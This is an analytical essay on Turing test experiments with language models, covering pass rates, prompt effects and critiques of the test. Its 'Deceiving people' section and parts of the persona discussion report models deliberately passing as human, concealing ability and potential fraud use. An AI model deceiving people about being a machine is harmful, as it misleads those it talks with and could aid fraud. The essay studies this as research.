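With a prompt called Dragon, GPT-3.5 passed in 14% of 28 games in Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment. Its pass rate in 2024 was 50%. Better instructions seem unlikely to explain the rise, because the 2024 prompt was Dragon with only small changes, such as telling the model that it was a Prolific worker and adding more recent news. Even with its best prompt in 2023, GPT-3.5 passed in only 20% of 79 games.

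A more gullible set of interrogators wouldn't explain GPT-3.5's rise either, since ELIZA's rate was 22% in both experiments, the human rate moved from 66% to 67%, and GPT-4 gained only four points. The 2023 players also hadn't just learned to recognise GPT-3.5 through practice, because it did about as badly against first-time players (16% of 19 games).

Two explanations remain plausible. One is that OpenAI had updated the model, since the 2024 experiment used "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125", a version dated 25 January 2024. The other is bad luck in 2023, which the software would have made permanent by giving fewer games to machines that started badly. Luck alone would not explain the result if the true pass rate was 50%, because four or fewer passes in 28 games would then happen about once in 10,000 attempts. With a true rate of 30%, it would happen about 5% of the time. Perhaps both explanations are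 right, and bad luck made a mediocre model look worse than it was before the update improved it.

GPT-4's results are a better guide to the effect of instructions. On the 2023 website, it passed in 21% of 43 games with a prompt from "Human or Not?" and in 50% of 855 games with a prompt called Dragon. That gap of 29 percentage points is larger than the 23-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the same prompt. Anyone who tested GPT-4 with the weaker prompt one year and the stronger prompt the next would have reported a large improvement, even though the model had not changed.

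### Why steady progress can look abrupt

Suppose that a machine's ability to seem human improves by equal steps. The bell-curve model used for the conversions turns that ability into a win rate:

win rate = Φ(x), where x = −d′/√2.

Here x is the machine's average advantage over the human witness, measured against the random variation from game to game. It is negative when the machine is less convincing than the human and zero when they are equally convincing. The results below assume that x rises by half a unit with each new model.

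| Model | x | Win rate | Gain | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1.5 | 7% | – | no |
| second | −1.0 | 16% | 9 points | no |
| third | −0.5 | 31% | 15 points | no |
| fourth | 0.0 | 50% | 19 points | yes |
| fifth | 0.5 | 69% | 19 points | yes |

This steady improvement looks abrupt partly because the curve is steepest in the middle, where the same half-unit improvement adds 19 points around the passing mark, compared with 9 at the beginning. The passing mark also reduces each result to a pass or a fail, so someone who followed only the announcements would hear of three failures and then a pass, although the fourth model improved by exactly as much as the second and third.

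The rule that a machine passes if its rate is not significantly below 50% still sets a cutoff between failing and passing, but lowers it to about 42% in an experiment with 100 games and about 46% in one with 400.

Gradual progress can produce an abrupt change in the headlines, but this doesn't show that progress was gradual, because x can also jump. In the five-minute experiments, GPT-4.5 had an x of about −0.37 with the plain prompt and 0.61 with the persona, so a page of instructions raised x by about two of the steps in the table. A much better prompt can therefore cause a real, sudden jump in the pass rate without any change in the model.

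### How pass rates could fall

Pass rates will not necessarily keep rising as models improve. Jones and Bergen point out that the results depend on what people expect of machines and of each other, and that these expectations may change quickly.

In a two-party test, interrogators can lower a machine's pass rate just by being more suspicious, although this also lowers the pass rate for humans. To lower it in a three-party test, they would have to learn which clues to trust. GPT-4.5's success depended on a casual style that most people took as a sign of a human. If a quarter of interrogators learned to take this style as a sign of a machine and reversed their verdicts, its win rate would fall from 73% to about 62%. If half did, it would fall to 50%.

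Colloquial language was such a misleading clue in the Finnish experiment. Segersven and Henttonen found 23 judgements in which a participant explicitly cited it as a sign of a human. Only 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Across all judgements, 66 were right and 70 wrong, so participants were at chance. If they had treated colloquial language as a sign of the machine in those 23 cases, the totals would have been 79 right and 57 wrong, an accuracy of 58% among the clear verdicts.

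Some evidence suggests that people familiar with AI are better at detecting it. In the speech test described in *Human or Machine?*, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. The paper concludes that passing may become harder for machines as the public gets used to them. Results from typed tests are less clear. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, players who knew more about language models were significantly more accurate (p = 0.012), but the later experiments found no consistent advantage. The models may have improved beyond what knowledgeable people could detect, or the 2023 experiment, with 4,730 games, may have been large enough to reveal a small effect.

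No experiment has yet shown pass rates falling as people become more familiar with chatbots. In Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, the share of humans judged to be human rose from 66% to 67% to 71%, whereas growing suspicion would have lowered it. LLaMa did worse in the later, 15-minute games, but so did ELIZA, and familiarity with modern chatbots is unlikely to explain ELIZA's decline.

### GPT-5 after GPT-4.5

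GPT-5's 59% pass rate is not good evidence that it is less convincing than GPT-4.5, or that people had become better at detecting AI. Among Prolific workers, the gap between the two models was 16 points before rounding, but LLaMa's pass rate also fell 9 points between the five-minute and 15-minute games, even though the model had not changed. Subtracting that drop leaves a gap of about 7 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 15 points, so GPT-5 could be somewhat less convincing than GPT-4.5, equally convincing or somewhat more convincing.

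Another disadvantage for GPT-5 was that Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt because it succeeded with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. Settling the question would require testing GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the same experiment, which is no longer possible.

### Newer models, speech and harder targets

Few published tests use a model newer than GPT-5. The Finnish experiment of May 2026 used ChatGPT 5.2, but it was small and had no weak machine for comparison, so its prompt is more interesting than its result. Segersven and Henttonen told the model they were organising a Turing test and asked it to suggest instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator.

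The model generated a persona of a Finnish student or employee between 18 and 35 who chats casually and is used to typing quickly on a phone. Its output also included advice to use short answers, incomplete sentences, occasional inconsistency and a little sarcasm, and to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The model's suggestions were much the same as the ideas in Jones and Bergen's earlier persona.

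A year earlier, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games when its prompt told it to seem human but not how. ChatGPT 5.2 could apparently write an effective persona when asked. The difference may reflect progress, or it may only show that asking a model to write a persona beforehand works better than expecting it to invent one during the conversation.

Machines still pass less often in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* tested nine systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and listeners judged them human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. GPT-4o had passed for human in 77% of its typed games. The listeners could not ask questions, a restriction that usually helps a machine, so the voice must have lowered these systems' pass rates a great deal. Ratings of the recordings support this. The systems scored close to humans on logic and memory, but their rhythm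 and intonation were too regular, and they seldom hesitated or said "um".

Imitating a particular person is harder too. Besides their own Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues describe a project based on a volunteer's ten years of private messages. Imitations made with current methods failed to convince people who knew the volunteer but did far better with strangers. A model that passes 50% of the time in typed chats between strangers can therefore still have low pass rates in other settings.

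### Forecasts and what happened

Turing predicted that by about 2000, the average interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Goostman fell short of this rate in 2014. By calculation, GPT-4 would have reached it in three-party games in 2023. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached it in actual games in 2025, about 25 years later than Turing predicted.

Turing's estimate of the necessary storage, a billion binary digits, was further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, each normally stored in 16 binary digits, so it takes up about 6,500 times as much storage as he estimated.

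On the radio in 1952, Turing was more cautious and said a machine would have no chance for "at least 100 years" if no questions were barred. Taken literally, this forecast was too pessimistic, since interrogators could ask GPT-5 anything they liked for 15 minutes and still preferred it to the human. If he meant determined questioning by people who know what to ask, the forecast could still prove right. Temtsin and colleagues, who quote the remark, decline to give their own date.

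Kurzweil's bet with Kapor runs until 2029 and is undecided. None of the results so far comes from the two-hour interviews that the bet's rules require.

Researchers have also wrongly predicted the results of their own experiments. Jones and Bergen expected GPT-4 to outperform GPT-3.5, and Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other language models may fail as GPT-4-Turbo did, and that such a rigorous test may not be worth repeating for several more generations of models. The results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make that doubtful, although neither model has been tested under the New Zealand conditions.

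Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, who once served as a human witness in a Turing test contest. He argues that the contest to watch will be the one held the year after a machine first passes, when people have had a chance to respond. The 15-minute replication came about a year after the first five-minute results, and the machines won again. But its human witnesses were ordinary Prolific workers with no special reason to try to beat the machines, so it was a weak test of his idea.

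### Gradual or abrupt?

The evidence suggests that pass rates really did rise between model generations. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 with nearly the same prompt, and GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o with the same plain instructions and the same interrogators. People also found GPT-5's written answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's. ELIZA's results stayed steady, so careless interrogators are unlikely to explain all of the rise.

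The evidence does not show whether pass rates rose gradually or abruptly. Each of these comparisons has only two models, one older and one newer, and two points fit a steady rise as well as a sudden jump. Combining the comparisons into one curve would mean mixing students with Prolific workers, plain prompts with personas, and chats with written answers. A controlled experiment has clearly measured only one jump, which was caused by the persona.

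A modest experiment could show whether pass rates rose steadily or in one step. Suppose researchers tested three models released at equal intervals, using the same prompt, and found win rates of 31% for the oldest and 69% for the newest. The middle model would win about 50% of its games if progress were steady, but close to 31% or 69% if the improvement came all at once. About 50 games with the middle model would have an 80% chance of detecting that 19-point gap. Researchers would have to retest the older models alongside the new ones, because their published rates come from different people and prompts.

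## What the first passes by language models show

When given a persona, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each won more than half of their three-party games overall. This is strong evidence that people can fail to recognise a language model in a short typed chat with a stranger. It is much weaker evidence that these models are intelligent or behave like humans in other respects, and it does not show whether they could do a person's job or defraud somebody.

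### Turing's argument about intelligence

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the imitation game. In Jones and Bergen's summary, he reasoned that people who cannot tell a human from a machine have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) points to Turing's comparison of his test to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a candidate who had only memorised phrases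 would soon struggle to answer.

Turing accepted that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person, so a failure does not show that a machine cannot think. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* similarly treats a pass as good evidence of intelligence but a failure as poor evidence against it. It adds that the test is not a good measure of whether a system is conscious or can feel pain.

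A pass is weaker evidence of intelligence if an unintelligent machine could easily pass too, and that depends on the questions. Turing's examiner asks questions that test whether a student understands poetry. Small talk reveals little about that kind of understanding, but most interrogators in the five-minute games made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

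The games may be better evidence of social skill, since half of them included questions about opinions, feelings or humour. In a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, Jones called this skill a flexible social intelligence. He thought it was hard to say whether the test could also identify general intelligence, because researchers understand even human intelligence poorly. GPT-4.5 had to follow each conversation and stay in character. However, ELIZA has no social understanding and won about as many games as GPT-4o did without a persona. Win rates therefore do not rank machines by social intelligence either.

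### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass the Turing test without being intelligent. For an hour-long test, programmers would list every typed conversation that could fit into an hour and keep those in which the machine's half sounds like a sensible person. Each time the interrogator typed a message, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with exactly the same exchange and send the next line from it. Its answers would always be sensible, although it would only be looking them up.

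Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. If he is right, no conversation alone can show whether a machine's replies are intelligent.

A rough calculation shows that nobody could build the machine. It assumes that the interrogator has only 1,000 possible messages to choose from at each turn, far fewer than in reality. A typical five-minute conversation in the 2026 experiments had four messages from the interrogator, so the table would need about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, replies. At 25 characters each, they would fill 25 terabytes, about 30 times the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B. A typical 15-minute conversation had 11 messages from the interrogator, so the table would need 10³³ replies, far more than all the world's computers could store.

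LLaMa therefore cannot work like Block's machine. It must produce replies much more efficiently, and it must also cope with conversations nobody has had before. This makes a pass by a real system better evidence than Block's example might suggest, but it does not refute him, because he was making a point of principle. Rapaport describes what language models do, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete", meaning that they continue a text the way people's writing would lead one to expect. Whether such a process can amount to thinking depends on what happens inside the model, which a win rate does not measure.

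### Human quirks

The cognitive scientist Robert French considers the test too demanding, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argues that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do, because interrogators could ask what he calls subcognitive questions, which probe the associations people form over a lifetime without noticing.

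In an earlier paper, published in 1990, he suggested, for example, asking both witnesses how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most people would dislike it, even if they could not fully explain why. An interrogator who had already collected ratings from many people could see which witness gave unusual answers. An intelligent being with a different body and upbringing would fail, so the test measures human quirks as well as intelligence.

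Language models have weakened this argument because they learn from text by people who have had the experiences they lack. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to French's idea by asking people and programs for the first word that a cue word brought to mind. Judges correctly identified 58% of the human answers and 47% of the machine answers, a d′ of only about 0.13. A simple trained program separated the two kinds of answer far better, so the machines' associations still differed from people's in ways the judges missed.

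French might therefore be right about an interrogator equipped with ratings and statistics. None of the interrogators in the 2026 experiments had such help.

His broader point, that passing the test takes more than intelligence, has held up well. In the five-minute games, some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's article that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by displaying knowledge. A machine that answered every question correctly would probably lose, so a highly intelligent machine would have to hide some of its ability.

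### The case against imitation as a goal

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argue that passing the test is not a sensible goal for AI and that following Turing's vision had become "actively harmful" to the field. Jones and Bergen credit them with two more specific objections: human judges are fallible, and a machine passes when judges fail to find a difference. ELIZA's victories support the first objection, but the second largely doesn't apply to GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate, which is a clear difference in the machine's favour.

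The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points without making the model any more capable, which is the best recent evidence for their main claim. A laboratory that wanted to maximise win rates could spend its time on personas like this one.

French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, similarly recommended building computers that interact with humans instead of imitating them. The idea has persisted since the first passes. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a news item from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a *Science* article that proposes to stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human.

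These are objections to imitation as a research goal, not to measuring it. The public has reason to want to know how well machines can pass for people, even if nobody should try to make them better at it.

In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Blay Whitby objects that the test, read as a definition of intelligence, is all or nothing, without any indication of what partial success would look like. Win rates do provide a scale, but only of how human a system seems. Whitby's claim that Turing was always careful to call it a game is not quite right, since Turing also called it a test, as Rapaport notes.

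### Pass rates and other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues report "minimal correlation" between how well machines pass as human and how well they do on other tests, which suggests that passing doesn't depend mainly on general ability. However, they compared the two directly only for picture captions.

Two standard scores, BLEU and CIDEr, measure how closely a program's caption matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. The program GIT scored higher than the program BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Captions from large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT were at least as hard to tell from human ones as those from programs built for captioning.

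The comparison involved only nine programs, so a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and a moderate relationship remains possible. In addition, BLEU and CIDEr measure the wording of captions, which is very different from mathematics or reasoning. In another of the project's tasks, naming the objects in a picture, the most convincing imitator also had outstanding accuracy scores.

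Zhang and colleagues give the example of a half-hidden dog that both people and a program mistake for a wolf. The program is wrong, but it has imitated people well.

The live games provide clearer evidence that a pass rate can rise without a gain in ability, since the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its knowledge. Ability still seems to matter, because GPT-4.5 outperformed LLaMa with the same persona. A pass rate therefore only partly reflects ability and is a poor substitute for tests of reasoning or knowledge. Jones and Bergen regard it as a complement to such tests, which are often narrow and may reward memorised answers. An interrogator can ask anything and follow up a weak reply, although few used that freedom to test reasoning.

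### Behaving like a human

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, although only through interrogators' ideas of what humans are like. The win rates show that a model seems human to people in a short chat, but showing that it behaves like a human would require comparing what models and people do across many situations.

Researchers who have made such comparisons have found differences. The trained programs that recognised machine-made word associations, captions and sentences relied on regularities that most readers overlooked. GPT-4.5's win rate, well above 50%, is another sign of a difference. The experiments also covered very little of human behaviour, only a few lines of typed English from a witness with nothing to do except chat.

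### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen see the test as fundamentally a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. They conclude that models could take over parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations without being detected, and could perhaps replace people in other interactions, from chats with strangers to friendships and romances.

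The evidence covers only the first step of that list, since the interrogators talked to strangers by text for up to 15 minutes. Models were less successful in the speech test and in Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment, where a model competed with a researcher in front of the researcher's acquaintances. Neither experiment used the same models and prompts as the 2026 games, but they suggest that success with strangers by text does not automatically carry over to acquaintances or to voice. No experiment has followed an impersonation over weeks of contact, where a model would have to remember what it had said and explain why it never met anybody.

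Passing as human also doesn't show that a model can do a person's job. The successful persona knew little, guessed when unsure and mostly answered in fewer than five words, which would make it a poor customer-service agent. With a different prompt the same model can give full and useful answers, but then it writes in the style that interrogators recognised as a machine's in most games. An employer would need evidence that a model can pass as human and answer well under the same instructions, which these experiments did not test.

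Jones and Bergen also warn of "counterfeit people", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They fear that simulated company could displace real relationships and might devalue them, as counterfeit money devalues a currency. The win rates show that such counterfeits are possible, but not how people would live with them.

### Deceiving people

The test measures deception more directly, because the machine has to make somebody believe something false. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego. One implication is that the models are good at lying.

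In one respect, the danger of deception is greater than the games' results indicate, because interrogators were looking for a machine and most people who meet a stranger online are not. A fraud victim also has no human witness to compare the machine with. Two-party tests are closer to that situation, although participants in them are also warned that the witness may be a machine.

A person who judged as well as the Prolific workers would learn little from suspecting that a stranger online was a machine. The workers took 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses and 33% of the real people for machines. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the strangers who contact this person online are machines as convincing as GPT-4 was in 2024. Among 1,000 strangers, the person would rightly suspect 23 of the 50 machines and wrongly suspect about 314 of the 950 people. Only about 7% of the suspects would be machines,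 hardly more than the 5% among all the strangers.

In other respects the games overstate the danger. Interrogators had nothing to lose, and they could not ask for a phone call, look up a profile or consult a friend. They also only had to give a verdict, whereas Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to hand over social security numbers or vote for a party. Believing that a stranger is human is only one step towards doing either. Measuring the other steps would require an experiment that also records what people do.

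Temtsin and colleagues point out that there is still no mature method for evaluating how well chatbots can deceive, and suggest using the imitation game as a "red flag". That seems about right, because a high pass rate is a good reason to investigate a system further but does not predict how many people would fall for a particular fraud. A high pass rate also justifies Jones's advice that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

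### Whether the test has been passed

Jones and Bergen conclude that language models have passed what they call the "standard or original" Turing test, with three parties, a five-minute limit and lay interrogators. Before the peer-reviewed version of their paper appeared, Giunti wrote that GPT-4.5's result, if confirmed, would be the first pass by his absolute criterion. The longer games, played with other models, have since supported the result, but nobody can repeat the experiment with GPT-4.5.

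Temtsin and colleagues give the most direct reply to the 2026 results. They call claims of a pass premature because no experiment has followed Turing's instructions exactly, and they object in particular to time limits, including the 15-minute one. They add that a chatbot could "steal time" by writing long replies, which leave the interrogator fewer chances to ask questions, and that nobody can control what online participants do during a game.

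The point about time is fair, but the other two explain little of the result. The persona produced very short replies, which take up little of an interrogator's time. Distracted interrogators would have pushed win rates towards 50%, not up to 73%, although distraction might also have made some human witnesses duller. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in New Zealand does not refute a claim about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which nobody has tested there.

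Temtsin and colleagues have a stronger case about the word "original". They follow a reading of Turing in which interrogators must be wrong about the machine as often as they are about a man posing as a woman. In New Zealand the men won 57% of their games. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games and LLaMa 56%, so the outcome of a proper comparison would be hard to predict. These figures are only a rough guide, because the New Zealand games had no time limit and took place in a laboratory with different participants. The models have passed the version that most researchers treat as standard but have not yet faced the comparison in Turing's first description.

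Other sceptics want more demanding interrogators. Rapaport borrows Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and argues that an ordinary person in a casual chat may accept a model that an expert would expose. He thinks there is no single Turing test, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many tests with many judges. Requiring experts may be sensible, but Turing said in 1952 that the jurors should not be experts on machines. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists for this reason.

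The disagreement is partly about what a pass would imply. Temtsin and colleagues regard it as evidence of humanlike intelligence and as a possible marker of artificial general intelligence, a term whose definition matters in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone who draws such large conclusions from a pass has good reason to want a strict test. Jones and Bergen conclude less from a pass, so they can accept a less demanding test. Either way, the test would be a poor basis for a contract, because a page of instructions can change the result so much.

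### Whether critics have moved the mark

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reports a common complaint that the standards change whenever AI improves. A friend of its author makes this complaint and thinks people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. We can check the complaint against the dates of the main conditions.

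| Condition | Who stated it | Year | Newer models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators are wrong as often as in a game between a man and a woman | Turing | 1950 | not tested |
| The right kind of process produces the answers | Block | 1981 | win rates cannot show this |
| The machine also has a body and acts in the world | Harnad | 1989 | not tested |
| Questions probe a lifetime of human associations | French | 1990 | not tested in live games |
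| Each interview lasts two hours | Kapor and Kurzweil | 2002 | not tested |
| Three parties and at least five minutes | Restrepo Echavarría | January 2025 | met in the 15-minute games |
| Three parties and no time limit | Temtsin and colleagues | January 2025 | one small Finnish test, inconclusive |

Five of the seven conditions are older than ChatGPT, and some are stricter than anything critics ask for now. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, Harnad (1992) argued that indistinguishability was a scientific criterion and not a matter of trickery. The bodily version in the table is his Total Turing Test. The Loebner Prize adopted it as the test for its gold medal, which was never awarded.

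The two conditions from January 2025 came after GPT-4's success in two-party tests but about two months before the GPT-4.5 preprint, so neither was an attempt to explain away the GPT-4.5 result. Three of the four researchers in the New Zealand group had also published *A Bona Fide Turing Test* in 2022. Restrepo Echavarría's conditions are especially useful because he was a sceptic. The five-minute games fall slightly short of them because many interrogators stopped early, but GPT-5 and LLaMa met them in the 15-minute games. Giunti objects that Turing meant five minutes as a maximum, which would make the condition stricter than necessary.

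After the 15-minute results were out, Temtsin and colleagues suggested that 15 minutes may still be too short. This is the clearest case of a demand added after a result, though it follows from their earlier objection to any time limit. The standard has also been lowered at times, as when the organisers of the 2014 event turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark of 30%.

After 2023, people mostly changed which of the old conditions they emphasised. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence* in Science. Jones and Bergen cite the article for the view that the three-party format is more demanding, as do Temtsin and colleagues. Emphasising that format was a reasonable response to the two-party passes, and models then passed in it too. Mitchell also argues that fluent conversation, like chess before it, is less conclusive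 evidence of general intelligence than people once assumed. The same year she told Communications of the ACM that the whole idea of the test "has been taken too literally".

Her argument is the best defence of changing one's standards. If people expected a task to require general intelligence, and a machine then manages it by narrower means, they have learned that the task doesn't require general intelligence. The defence is less convincing when a critic never states what result they would accept.

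Many researchers can't fairly be accused of changing their standard when language models passed the Turing test, because they had stopped relying on it long before. Pantsar (2025) observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that reports of passes have had relatively little effect on AI research, although almost every textbook presents the test as important. The accusation is fairest against people who cited the test as a barrier while machines failed it and called it meaningless once machines passed. Showing that someone did this would take statements by the same person from before and after the passes, but the published dispute consists mostly of different people defending positions they have held for years.
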